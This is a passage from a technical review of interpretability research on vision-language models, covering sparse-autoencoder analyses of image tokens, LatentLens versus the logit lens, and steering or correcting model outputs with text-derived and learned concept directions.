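Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the experiment with more models, again freezing the encoder and the language model and training a linear projector. Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters showed the late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues had found. The labels of text features also matched the images better in later Gemma layers, whether the encoder was CLIP, DINOv2 or I-JEPA.

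Image and text features did not converge in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its image tokens had high reconstruction error and too many active entries in every layer, and the labels rarely fitted. By these measures, image tokens do not automatically turn into text features as they pass through a language model.

Some of the difference between Gemma and Llama may come from their SAEs, which are from separate projects, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. An SAE that generalises poorly to unusual activations would make image tokens look unlike text tokens at every depth, even if the language model processed the two similarly. Testing a second set of SAEs on the same Llama model would show how much of the difference comes from the SAEs.

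A decoder can still get information from image tokens that don't resemble text in this sense. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the Llama model correctly answered 41.0% of the questions in GQA, a benchmark about photographs, compared with 43.5% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The Llama model is four times the size, though, so it might have been expected to do better.

Kravets and colleagues then trained new projectors with an additional goal. Besides helping the model answer correctly, the projector had to produce image tokens that the text SAEs could rebuild at the first five layers:

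$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{l=0}^{4} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(v^{\,l}) - v^{\,l} \rVert_2^2.$$

With this loss, image tokens matched text in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer, in both Llama and Gemma. The lower error was expected because training minimised it. The labels are more informative because the loss did not involve them. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma model, labels fit about three times as often on average, and Llama reached similar rates.

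The effect on performance varied. With DINOv2, the Llama model's GQA score rose from 41.0% to 51.6%, while the smaller Gemma model's fell from 43.5% to 42.1%. A frozen language model can evidently work with image tokens that resemble text from the start. The late convergence in Gemma therefore results from how people usually train projectors and is not necessary for processing an image.

### Reading image tokens as words

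Rajaram and colleagues cite two earlier logit lens studies, including the one by Neo and colleagues, as evidence that image features move towards the vocabulary in later layers. Venhoff and colleagues object that the logit lens is uninformative in early layers, since activations resemble the output vocabulary only near the end of the model. Text tokens are also hard to interpret with it in early layers. An increase in similarity between image features and the vocabulary may therefore show only that both image and text tokens get closer to the output with depth.

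In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of readout matters. They connected three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to three vision encoders, training a new projector for each of the nine combinations. At each layer they tested, they looked up the five words closest to each of 100 image tokens. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the words fitted the marked region, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. Its judgements agreed substantially with human judgements on 1,020 examples.

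| What the image token is compared with | Share of image tokens with a fitting word |
|---|---|
| Output vocabulary (logit lens) | Below 25% in early layers of all nine models; much higher later in six of them, reaching 60–80% with OLMo |
| Word embeddings at the input | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with LLaMA3, below 20% with Qwen2 |
| Text activations from inside the language model (LatentLens) | 60–85% at all layers in almost all models, falling to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models |

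With the logit lens, six models show the familiar pattern of more image tokens becoming readable in deeper layers. With LatentLens, most of the same tokens are readable as soon as they enter the decoder.

The new method first runs about three million short image captions through the language model, without images, and stores the activation of each word in its context at eight layers. It then compares an image token with all the stored activations by cosine similarity and returns the closest ones, from any layer. For example, an image token from a church tower might be closest to the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

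LatentLens and the logit lens also measure different things. Krojer and colleagues give an example in which the image contains the printed word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch" for that image token, while the logit lens returned "potato", because it shows the word the model would predict next. A token can therefore count as unreadable under the logit lens even if it represents its region well.

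LatentLens has an advantage unrelated to how the model represents images, because all its candidates are whole words from image captions, whereas the output vocabulary includes word fragments, punctuation and many languages. Five common caption words such as "sky" or "wall" also have a fair chance of fitting something in a photograph. Judging each token's words against an unrelated image would show how much of the 60–85% is luck. The size of the collection matters less, since 67% of tokens were still readable with a random 1% of the stored activations, compared with 72% with the full set in the same three models.

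In six ready-made VLMs, the results are more mixed. On average, LatentLens made 86% of image tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B. The averages were 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model studied doesn't hold for the last two. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words found by LatentLens affect what a model writes.

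### Images may stay put while text moves

LatentLens also records which text layer the closest matches come from. Image tokens at the input were most similar to text from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to text at the input. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, most of these matches came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap and found it in the six ready-made VLMs as well. They report that image tokens change very little from layer to layer.

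This suggests a different explanation for the late convergence in Gemma. The layer 2 SAE was trained on text activations from layer 2, which still mostly represent individual words. If an image token already resembles text from layer 10, that SAE will reconstruct it poorly. Text activations at deeper layers carry more meaning from context, so SAEs trained on them reconstruct the image token better. The measured gap would shrink even if the image token stayed the same, because the text activations had become more similar to it.

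Krojer and colleagues did not run LatentLens on Gemma, so this explanation is a conjecture for that model. It could also partly explain the Llama results. In Krojer and colleagues' LLaMA3 models, image tokens at every depth were closest to text from one particular layer, so comparing them with text from their own layer would work poorly at almost every depth. But the SAE for that one layer should still have worked, and Kravets and colleagues report high error throughout. Their model was also a slightly different version of Llama with a simpler projector.

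The LatentLens results also show some convergence. The cosine similarity between image tokens and their closest text matches typically grows with depth, even where the share of readable tokens stays about the same. This could mean that image tokens represent concepts increasingly as text does, or that activations in deep layers are more alike in general. Comparing this increase with the increase for random pairs of image and text tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

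Training a decoder on images does not seem to make its text representations more like those of a vision model. Singh and colleagues compared a decoder's average activation for a text with DINOv2's vector for the matching image. Decoders trained on images were no closer to DINOv2 in structure than the text-only models they came from. Any growing similarity between image and text features inside a VLM therefore probably comes from how the model processes its inputs.

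One could test the mid-layer explanation by training a separate probe on text at each layer and applying each probe to image tokens from every layer, after subtracting each modality's average. If image tokens become more like text as they pass through the decoder, the same text probe should work better on image tokens from deeper layers. If text instead becomes more like image tokens, a probe trained on text from layer 10 should already work on image tokens from layer 2, while one trained on text from layer 2 should fail on image tokens from any layer.

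## Steering image perception with directions taken from text

If a decoder uses the same direction for pizza in a photograph and for the word "pizza", a vector computed from the word alone should work as a steering vector. Adding it to the image tokens of a photograph of hay bales should make the model describe pizza. Rajaram and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, and it did not work. Other researchers have found text-derived vectors that do change what a model writes about an image.

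### Two tests on LLaVA-NeXT

The researchers kept the procedure and scoring that they had used for image-derived vectors. Only the source of the vector changed, in two ways:

- *Output vocabulary.* They subtracted the source word's output vector from the target word's and scaled the result to length 1.
- *Hidden activations.* They ran the class names through the decoder as text and built the vector from the activations at the layer of interest.

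Neither kind of vector worked better than random vectors at any of the several strengths tested, while differences between image averages worked far better than both. Rajaram and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising because text-like features appear in the image tokens only in later layers, when the decoder no longer uses those tokens for its description. If so, an early edit would fail because the image tokens don't yet contain text-like features, and a late edit would fail because it no longer affects the description.

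The vectors may also be unsuitable. The model compares an output vector with the activation after the last layer, and training doesn't require earlier layers to use the same direction. In Qwen3-VL-4B, de Senneville and colleagues steered attributes well with the same kind of difference after multiplying it by the decoder's transposed Jacobian. A word's output vector may therefore be useful for steering after such a conversion, although their result came from a different model and layer.

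The hidden-activation test has a different weakness, which is that the activation for a bare class name reflects only one example, including anything peculiar to that word. The activation also comes from the layer that the researchers want to steer, and text from that layer may not be the best match for the image tokens there. In the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, image tokens at the decoder's input were most similar to text from the middle layers.

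### Removing objects that are not in the photograph

Rajaram and colleagues modelled their tests on earlier work by Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. That study used text vectors to remove hallucinated objects, meaning objects that a model mentions but the photograph does not show. If $t$ is the activation for the object's name and $k$ is an image token's vector, the edit is

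$$k \leftarrow k - \alpha\, \frac{k^\top t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t \qquad \text{if } k^\top t > 0.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this erases the component along $t$. In LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used $\alpha = 3.5$, which reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times as large. The edit therefore pushes image tokens away from the word.

They chose the layer to edit and the layer that supplied the text activation separately. For LLaVA-1.5, the best combination was an edit at layer 19 with a text activation from layer 21. For InstructBLIP, whose language model was not trained on images, it was an edit at layer 1 with a text activation from layer 2.

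Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. When they targeted one object at a time, it disappeared from the description at these rates:

| Model | Hallucinated objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.0% | 6.9% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 83.3% | 16.2% |

They suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because the image tokens represent them more weakly.

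When the researchers targeted all of LLaVA's hallucinated objects at once, 72.8% of them disappeared, but the total number of hallucinations fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. The new descriptions must have contained many hallucinations that the old ones did not.

The experiment did not include a comparison with random vectors or the names of unrelated objects. The edits against real objects are a partial control, because they used the same method and slightly increased the number of hallucinated objects, to 4,583. This suggests that subtracting an arbitrary object's vector does not reduce hallucinations.

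Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, editing at layer 24 with text representations from layer 22. This time, they used low logit lens probabilities to detect which objects were hallucinated. On 500 photographs, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 23.8% to 17.2%, and the share of real objects mentioned stayed the same.

This result is hard to reconcile with Rajaram and colleagues' explanation, since layer 24 is twice as deep as the point where zeroing the image tokens stopped affecting coherence. But that test measured only coherence, and image tokens at layer 24 can still influence which objects a description mentions, at least when the evidence for an object is weak.

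### Adding a colour or a skill

Jiang and colleagues left adding objects to future work. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) came closer to this with a colour test in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave a plain yellow-orange image to PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They then took the direction of a "red" feature from an SAE trained on the original text-only Gemma and added it to the image tokens at layer 20.

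As the strength increased, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and finally to red. With similar edits, it changed to teal and then blue for a green image, and to purple and then blue for a red one. The vector came from a model that had never processed an image, so some of the text model's colour directions seem to have survived training on images. However, there are few examples and no random-vector control.

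Gan and colleagues mostly studied whether text vectors can make VLMs more accurate. They wrote about 20 sentences for each of four broad categories, including spatial relations and counting. In "The cat is on the table", for example, the key word is "on". Their most effective vector, which they call mean shift, is the difference in means between the key words and other words in the same sentences. It represents spatial relations in general and does not favour "left" over "right".

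They chose the layer and steering strength using several hundred questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual tasks, and tested on 150 others. The table shows accuracy with mean-shift vectors.

| Model | Task | No steering | Text tokens only | Image tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Spatial relations | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Spatial relations | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
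| Idefics3-8B | Spatial relations | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

The largest gains required steering the text tokens. Steering only the image tokens changed the number of correct answers out of 150 by between −1 and +5, which could easily be chance. So these results hardly conflict with the failure on LLaVA-NeXT, where the researchers edited only image tokens.

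Gains on other datasets were sometimes much larger. On CLEVR, which has synthetic images of simple shapes, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. But Gan and colleagues chose separately for each dataset whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both, so the result does not show that steering the image tokens had an effect.

It is also unclear whether steering helped the model perceive the shapes better. Without steering, Idefics3 did worse on CLEVR than on the harder Super-CLEVR (66.5%), so something other than vision may have lowered its score. All three kinds of steering vector improved its CLEVR accuracy by at least 24 percentage points. A comparison with random vectors would have shown whether the improvement depended on the concept of counting.

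### Emotions from stories

Xing and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that text directions can work at the image tokens. They built vectors for six emotions by averaging activations over the words of many written stories. They subtracted the mean over all six emotions and removed directions that also varied between neutral examples. They applied the same steps to vectors from photographs of faces.

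Vectors derived from text steered Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B about as well as those derived from images when the researchers added either kind to the image tokens of new face photographs.

Yet the text and image vectors for the same emotion were not very similar, with cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Suppose the cosine is 0.25 and both vectors have length 1. The text vector is then

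$$v_{\text{text}} = 0.25\, v_{\text{image}} + 0.97\, u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to the image vector. If only the component along $v_{\text{image}}$ mattered and effects were roughly linear, the text vector would have a quarter of the image vector's effect. Its effect was much larger, so the decoder must also respond to $u$. A low cosine between image and text directions therefore does not rule out steering one with the other.

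*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested text-derived vectors in models that generate both text and images, adding the vectors during image generation. In one model, UniAR, they had on average 84% of the effect of image-derived vectors, although transfer failed for left and right. These results concern image tokens that the model generates, so they are only indirect evidence about how a VLM interprets a photograph.

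### What could reconcile the results

The edits below were all at the image tokens.

| Study | Source of the text vector | Intended change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Class names | Replace the main object | Ratings of long answers | No better than random |
| Jiang and colleagues | Object names | Remove an object | Whether the description mentions it | 83–86% of hallucinated objects removed, 7–16% of real ones |
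| Gan and colleagues, colour test | A feature of a text SAE | Change a colour | Probability of colour words | Gradual change to the target colour |
| Xing and colleagues | Averages over many stories | Change an emotion | Log-probability of emotion words | About the same as image-derived vectors |

Much of the difference is probably due to what each study tried to change. Rajaram and colleagues wanted the model to describe a different object instead of the main one in a photograph, whereas changing a colour or an emotion keeps the same object. Even without replacing it, Jiang and colleagues removed a real object from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions only 7% of the time.

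The measures also differ, and a shift from "yellow" to "orange" shows up in word probabilities long before it changes a 200-token answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because image-derived vectors succeeded on the same ratings in LLaVA-NeXT.

The depths at which edits worked do not favour the explanation that late edits fail because the decoder has stopped using the image tokens. Emotion vectors worked two thirds of the way through three newer models, and the hallucination edits worked at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT itself. PaliGemma2 is a special case because its image tokens have access to the question, so the decoder may keep relying on them in later layers.

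The easiest difference to test is the source of the vector. One could give LLaVA-NeXT many sentences about pizza and many about hay, average the activations for each, and add the difference between the averages to the image tokens. Choosing the text layer separately from the edited layer would avoid assuming that images and text match at the same layer. If these vectors also did no better than random ones, the case that LLaVA-NeXT has separate directions for objects in text and in images would be much stronger.

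### Training the projector to use text directions

Kravets and colleagues' method, VISTA, keeps the language model frozen and trains the projector with an additional SAE loss, so that a text-trained SAE can rebuild the image tokens from text features. The method therefore does not rely on shared directions arising by themselves.

Each of these features has a direction $d$ and a label, such as "dog". To edit one object, the experimenter selects the image tokens that cover it and applies one of two changes:

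$$v \leftarrow v - \beta\, d_{\text{source}} \quad \text{(removal)}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \alpha\, d_{\text{target}} \quad \text{(replacement)}.$$

Kravets and colleagues used a strength of 10 for both and edited the first three layers of Gemma models or the first two layers of Llama models. In one example, adding "dog" to the tokens covering a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on the couch with a pillow. Subtracting "cat" made it describe a person on the couch, perhaps because the edited tokens still had to contain something.

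They measured success on 100 COCO photographs in which the object filled 2 to 30% of the image. A language model gave each new description a score from 0 to 2:

- 0 if the edit failed, which for replacements includes any description that still mentions the original object
- 1 if it succeeded but the description also gained details that are not in the photograph
- 2 if it succeeded without inventing other details

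The comparison methods, VisionSAE and PatchSAE, train SAEs on CLIP's features and steer the vision encoder. VisionSAE works with features of the whole image and PatchSAE with individual patches. Each cell in the table lists how many photographs scored 2, 1 and 0, followed by the mean. The VISTA and ordinary-projector rows use Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
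| VisionSAE | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 (1.06) | 8 / 49 / 43 (0.65) |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 (0.65) | 34 / 31 / 35 (0.99) |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 (1.43) | 59 / 28 / 13 (1.46) |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 (0.40) | 7 / 4 / 89 (0.18) |
| Ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 (0.22) | 3 / 0 / 97 (0.06) |
| Ordinary projector | CLIP | 13 / 20 / 67 (0.46) | 16 / 6 / 78 (0.38) |

Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA's mean score was 35% higher than that of the best comparison method for removal (1.43 against 1.06) and 47% higher for replacement (1.46 against 0.99). In the removal task, VISTA made the object disappear about as often as VisionSAE did (in 96 photographs against 95), and its advantage was that it invented fewer other details.

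The improvements also depend on the encoder. VISTA used DINOv2, while both comparison methods used CLIP, and VISTA did worse than either of them when it used CLIP too.

The ordinary projector with DINOv2 is a better comparison because only the SAE loss differs. Adding the target direction replaced the object in 3 of 100 photographs without that loss and in 87 with it. This shows that training can make images and text share directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary VLMs already do. With the ordinary projector and CLIP, the object was replaced in 22 photographs in Gemma-2-2B, but no ordinary projector gave more than 2 replacements in Llama-3.1-8B.

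The language model was the same in both conditions, so it didn't need any training on images to respond to text directions at the image tokens. The failures may occur because an ordinary projector's output lies too far from the activations that text produces, or because its image tokens have larger norms, which makes an edit of strength 10 relatively weaker. Scaling each edit to the norm of the tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

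To check that the edits did more than promote the word "dog", Kravets and colleagues also applied the cat-to-dog change to the text tokens. With the photograph present, the model then described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. Only the edit to the image tokens produced a description that kept the couch and replaced the cat with a dog. They ran this check on one photograph.

### The vision encoder and the cost in accuracy

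Editing one region works only if an object's features are in the tokens that cover it. To measure this, the researchers took the strongest text features for each of 380 photographs and kept those whose labels matched an object in the picture. Localisation is the share of these features whose most active token lies inside the object's bounding box.

The table compares three encoders, including I-JEPA, which learns from images without captions. It also shows how the SAE loss changed accuracy on GQA and on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present.

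| Language model | Encoder | Localisation | GQA, without → with SAE loss | POPE, without → with SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 0.927 | 43.5% → 42.1% | 76.6% → 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 0.702 | 40.5% → 39.2% | 74.1% → 73.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 0.201 | 43.0% → 41.0% | 81.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 0.918 | 47.4% → 47.3% | 83.8% → 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 0.717 | 44.9% → 42.4% | 78.7% → 77.8% |
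| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 0.642 | 49.6% → 44.2% | 83.1% → 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 0.913 | 41.0% → 51.6% | 76.6% → 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 0.770 | 39.6% → 44.5% | 75.6% → 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 0.261 | 41.3% → 44.5% | 76.3% → 79.2% |

Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low localisation to its training, which rewards matching whole images to captions and does little to preserve the location of details. But CLIP's tokens retain information about where objects are. When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, the object usually disappeared from the description. The localisation score uses only the most active token for each feature, so a few background tokens with unusually large activations could lower it considerably.

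With DINOv2, accuracy falls slightly for both Gemma models, while Llama's accuracy rises with every encoder. The largest drop occurs when CLIP is paired with the larger Gemma, at 5.4 percentage points on GQA and 6.7 on POPE. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, applying the SAE loss to every layer made the feature labels fit the images less well than applying it to the best subset of layers. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because that setting kept benchmark performance closest to the ordinary projector's.

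## Correcting model errors with concept directions

Correcting a model's mistakes is harder than steering it to an answer the experimenter has chosen, such as describing a dog instead of a cat, because the experimenter isn't given the right answer for a new photograph. The same editing rule has to apply to every image and fix wrong answers without changing right ones.

### Where the decoder keeps an object's location

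Spatial questions are a natural target, since VLMs often fail them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for the place where the decoder stores an object's location when the question is, say, whether the dog is left or right of the cat. They ran the model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then copied some activations from the mirrored run into the original one at a single layer. If $P$ is the score of the original's correct answer, the effect of copying at layer $L$ is

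$$\frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{copied at } L}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model answers as it would for the mirrored photograph.

Copying the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while the effect of copying all the text tokens grew. Copying only the words that name the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about an object's location therefore seems to pass from the image tokens to the object's name in the question, such as "dog", and from there to the answer.

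As a control, the researchers changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, and the results were mostly noise. This control is weak because changing the colours barely affects a left-or-right answer. The ratio's denominator is therefore close to zero, which would make the ratio noisy whatever the copied activations contained.

To isolate location, Kang and colleagues placed synthetic objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid on natural backgrounds. They recorded the activation $\phi_o(i,j)$ at the object's name, subtracted the object's average over all 16 cells, and averaged the result over $N$ objects:

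$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{o} \left[ \phi_o(i,j) - \bar\phi_o \right].$$

The binding is linear, $\phi_o(i,j) \approx \bar\phi_o + \Delta(i,j)$, where the vectors $\Delta(i,j)$ are called spatial IDs. They don't depend on the object, so the same vector marks the top left corner for a dog and for a chair. In the middle layers, the 16 spatial IDs form a rough grid in the right order. This could happen if an attention head at the word "dog" copies from the image token where the dog is, because it would also copy that token's position information, through the same matrix for every object.

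The steering test used photographs from COCO-Spatial, a set of questions about where objects are. For each question, the researchers added the spatial ID most likely to reverse the model's preference between the right answer and its opposite. Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the median success rate was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The spatial IDs came from synthetic scenes, so they transfer to real ones. The high rate for random vectors suggests that the edit is large. In the basic procedure, the added vector is five times as long as the activation it changes.

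This experiment shows that the models use the location vectors, but the steering mostly turns right answers into wrong ones. In one published example, steering corrected a wrong answer about a bottle and a plant, but the experimenter had to choose which way to move the objects.

Video models seem to handle time similarly. Kang and colleagues used synthetic eight-frame videos to derive vectors for when an object appears. On real videos, the vectors for late frames moved LLaVA-Video's answers towards "after", and those for early frames moved them towards "before".

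### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Spatial IDs may be more useful for diagnosing why a model fails. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model, which made the most mistakes on COCO-Spatial. They read each object's location from the activation at its name and compared it with the true location. When the models answered wrongly, these readings deviated towards the opposite side much more often. The error was therefore usually present before the decoder began to reason about left and right, unlike in a cognitive failure, where the correct information reaches the last token.

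Kang and colleagues blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph to test whether errors came from the vision encoder or the decoder. Blurring other parts had relatively more effect on LLaVA's wrong answers than on its right ones, so they conclude that its encoder had failed to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the transfer from image to text. They call both conclusions preliminary. Blurring changes the input to both the encoder and the decoder, so LLaVA's errors could also come from the decoder. An attention head there that copies from the wrong image tokens would also make the answer depend on the wrong part of the picture.

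The same vectors show that LLaVA-1.5-7B confuses height with depth. Steering it towards a higher position raised the probability of "above" and lowered that of "below", as expected, but it also raised the probability of "front" and lowered that of "behind". A flat grid of locations has no separate direction for distance from the camera, so the model may be using an object's height in the picture to answer questions about depth.

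### Overlapping vectors and confused objects

Some errors involve several objects. A model asked to find a purple heart among coloured shapes may report one that isn't there because the picture contains a purple star and a blue heart. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* tests whether such errors occur where concept vectors overlap. It studies Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

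The researchers made synthetic images of single coloured shapes. For each concept, they averaged the relevant image tokens at the projector's output and subtracted the overall mean. To check that the decoder uses the resulting vectors, they replaced one colour's component with another's in the image tokens of real photographs. After one such edit, Qwen described a red rose as blue. The table shows how often the model reported the new colour, as a percentage of 300 edits on 60 photographs.

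| Direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Trained probe, main components only | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Class means | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The probes recognised colours in new synthetic images at least 99.6% of the time, but in two models their directions had almost no steering effect. In de Senneville and colleagues' experiments on ordinary photographs, well-trained probes steered attributes better than class means. The synthetic training images were cleaner, with isolated shapes that differ only in colour, and this probably explains much of the reversal, although the probes and the editing rule also differed between the studies.

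For combinations such as "red square", the edit had to remove one object and add another without changing the model's answer about a third object. Edits using class means succeeded in 78.1% of cases in Qwen and 75.3% in Gemma, but only 35.9% in InternVL. Edits to the shape of objects in real photographs succeeded at most about a quarter of the time. All these tests began with images the model had answered questions about correctly, so they measure how reliably an edit causes an error.

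In the search task, with 2 to 40 shapes per image, spontaneous errors were linked to similarity between object vectors. For each image, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the requested object's vector and that of any other object present. They then grouped the images by this similarity and calculated accuracy in each group. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97 when the requested object was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Higher similarity thus went with more missed objects when the requested object was present and more invented ones when it was absent.

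These correlations look stronger than they would for individual images, because averaging within groups removes most of the noise. The overlap also depends almost entirely on whether two objects share a colour or a shape. Any theory in which similar-looking objects are easy to confuse would predict the same trend.

A second task provides better evidence because it compares the vectors with a simpler measure, distance on the colour wheel. The models had to pick which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a target colour. They tended to be more confident when one square stood out clearly as the closest match. This correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when the researchers used vector similarity, and 0.60 to 0.66 when they used colour-wheel distance. Both measures predicted the chosen square around 70% of the time. Overlap between vectors therefore provides information about the models' uncertainty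 beyond that provided by colour alone.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) also attributes search errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to partly overlapping representations, which interfere with attention. A direct test would push the vectors of two easily confused objects apart and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes.

### One average vector for several tasks

A simple way to correct a model's errors is to average the difference between its activations for right and wrong answers over many examples, then add that average to its activations for every new question. *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not help LLaVA-1.5-7B on CV-Bench, whose questions cover spatial relations, counting, distance and depth.

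They attribute the failure to the geometry of the differences. Even within one task, the examples form clusters whose directions have little in common. For distance questions, the average cosine between the directions of five representative examples was 0.03. The mean of five perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each of them. The measured similarity between the clusters and the overall mean was close to this, at 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth. One cluster of relation questions pointed slightly away from the mean.

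MAST chooses a direction for each question instead:

1. For each labelled example, it computes $\delta$, the mean activation over a correct answer minus that over an incorrect one. It also stores the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any answer.
2. It groups the examples of each task into five clusters by their last-token activations and picks a central example, the medoid, from each.
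3. For a new question, it finds the three medoids whose last-token activations are most similar and adds a weighted average of their directions at one layer.

Each cluster's direction is a blend of the medoid's own $\delta$ and a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\delta = \bar\delta + BB^\top(\delta - \bar\delta),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the cluster's mean and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions along which the cluster varies most. This is the low-rank subspace. A variant, MAST-PR, trains a linear probe to recognise the kind of question from the last token and gives more weight to the directions that worked best for that kind on validation data.

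| LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy in % | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.6 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 50.9 |
| Random vector | 59.4 | 49.5 | 27.1 | 73.3 | 52.3 |
| One average vector | 56.2 | 46.7 | 22.9 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| MAST | 79.0 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 68.0 |
| MAST-PR | 87.7 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 90.4 | 76.1 |

Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose from 77.4% to 80.8% with MAST and to 82.3% with MAST-PR. Chen and colleagues took 128 examples per task from COCO training images, chose settings on a fifth of CV-Bench, and tested on the rest. The test questions were new but covered the same four tasks.

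The choice of cluster accounts for nearly all of MAST's gain. Without the low-rank step, the average was still 67.7%, but with one cluster per task it fell to 39.5%. The subspace matters more in MAST-PR. Its probe often mistakes depth questions for distance questions, and its accuracy on depth is 9 points lower than MAST's. When the researchers applied the distance weights to every depth question, accuracy fell to 12.1%.

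The model has probably not become better at seeing. Distance questions in CV-Bench have two options, so an unsteered score of 23.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing and suggests a problem with how the model answers. MAST may also work partly as a hidden classifier. The last token can hold the right answer even in a cognitive failure, so labelled examples with similar last tokens may share that answer. Their directions would then push the model towards it. Comparing the medoids' answers with the correct ones would test this.

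As a control, Chen and colleagues replaced the right-minus-wrong directions with the difference between an instruction to use the image and one to ignore it. Steering then lowered accuracy on the validation questions from 47.3% to 22.0%. They point out that other instructions might work better, but the published gains depend on directions computed from labelled answers.

### A learned module instead of a fixed vector

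One can train a small network to compute directions instead of storing them. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added such a network to LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the model's own weights unchanged. The network has 0.14% as many parameters as the VLM, and all the decoder's layers share it.

The user provides two short texts, one for the desired behaviour and one for its opposite, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels like an obligation". At each layer and token, the module receives the activations of both texts, the current activation $x$, and the activation the model would have had without steering. One part proposes a change $h$, and another produces a gate $g$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry:

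$$z = x + \lambda\,(g \odot h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The edit can thus differ for every word the model writes, and nobody has to choose a layer.

Training used 61,391 images with responses written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On five pairs of texts not in the training data, the steered descriptions scored 0.71 out of 1 for conveying the desired attitude, compared with 0.57 for the best fixed-vector method. The paper names two models as the judge, one of which also wrote the training responses. In a small blind test, human raters also preferred the module, by 7.1 to 6.2 out of 10.

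The module's main drawback is that it slows the model down. It needs an extra pass through the model to obtain the unsteered activations, which nearly doubles the computation and raises GPU time from 137 to 372 milliseconds in the published measurement.

### Fewer invented objects

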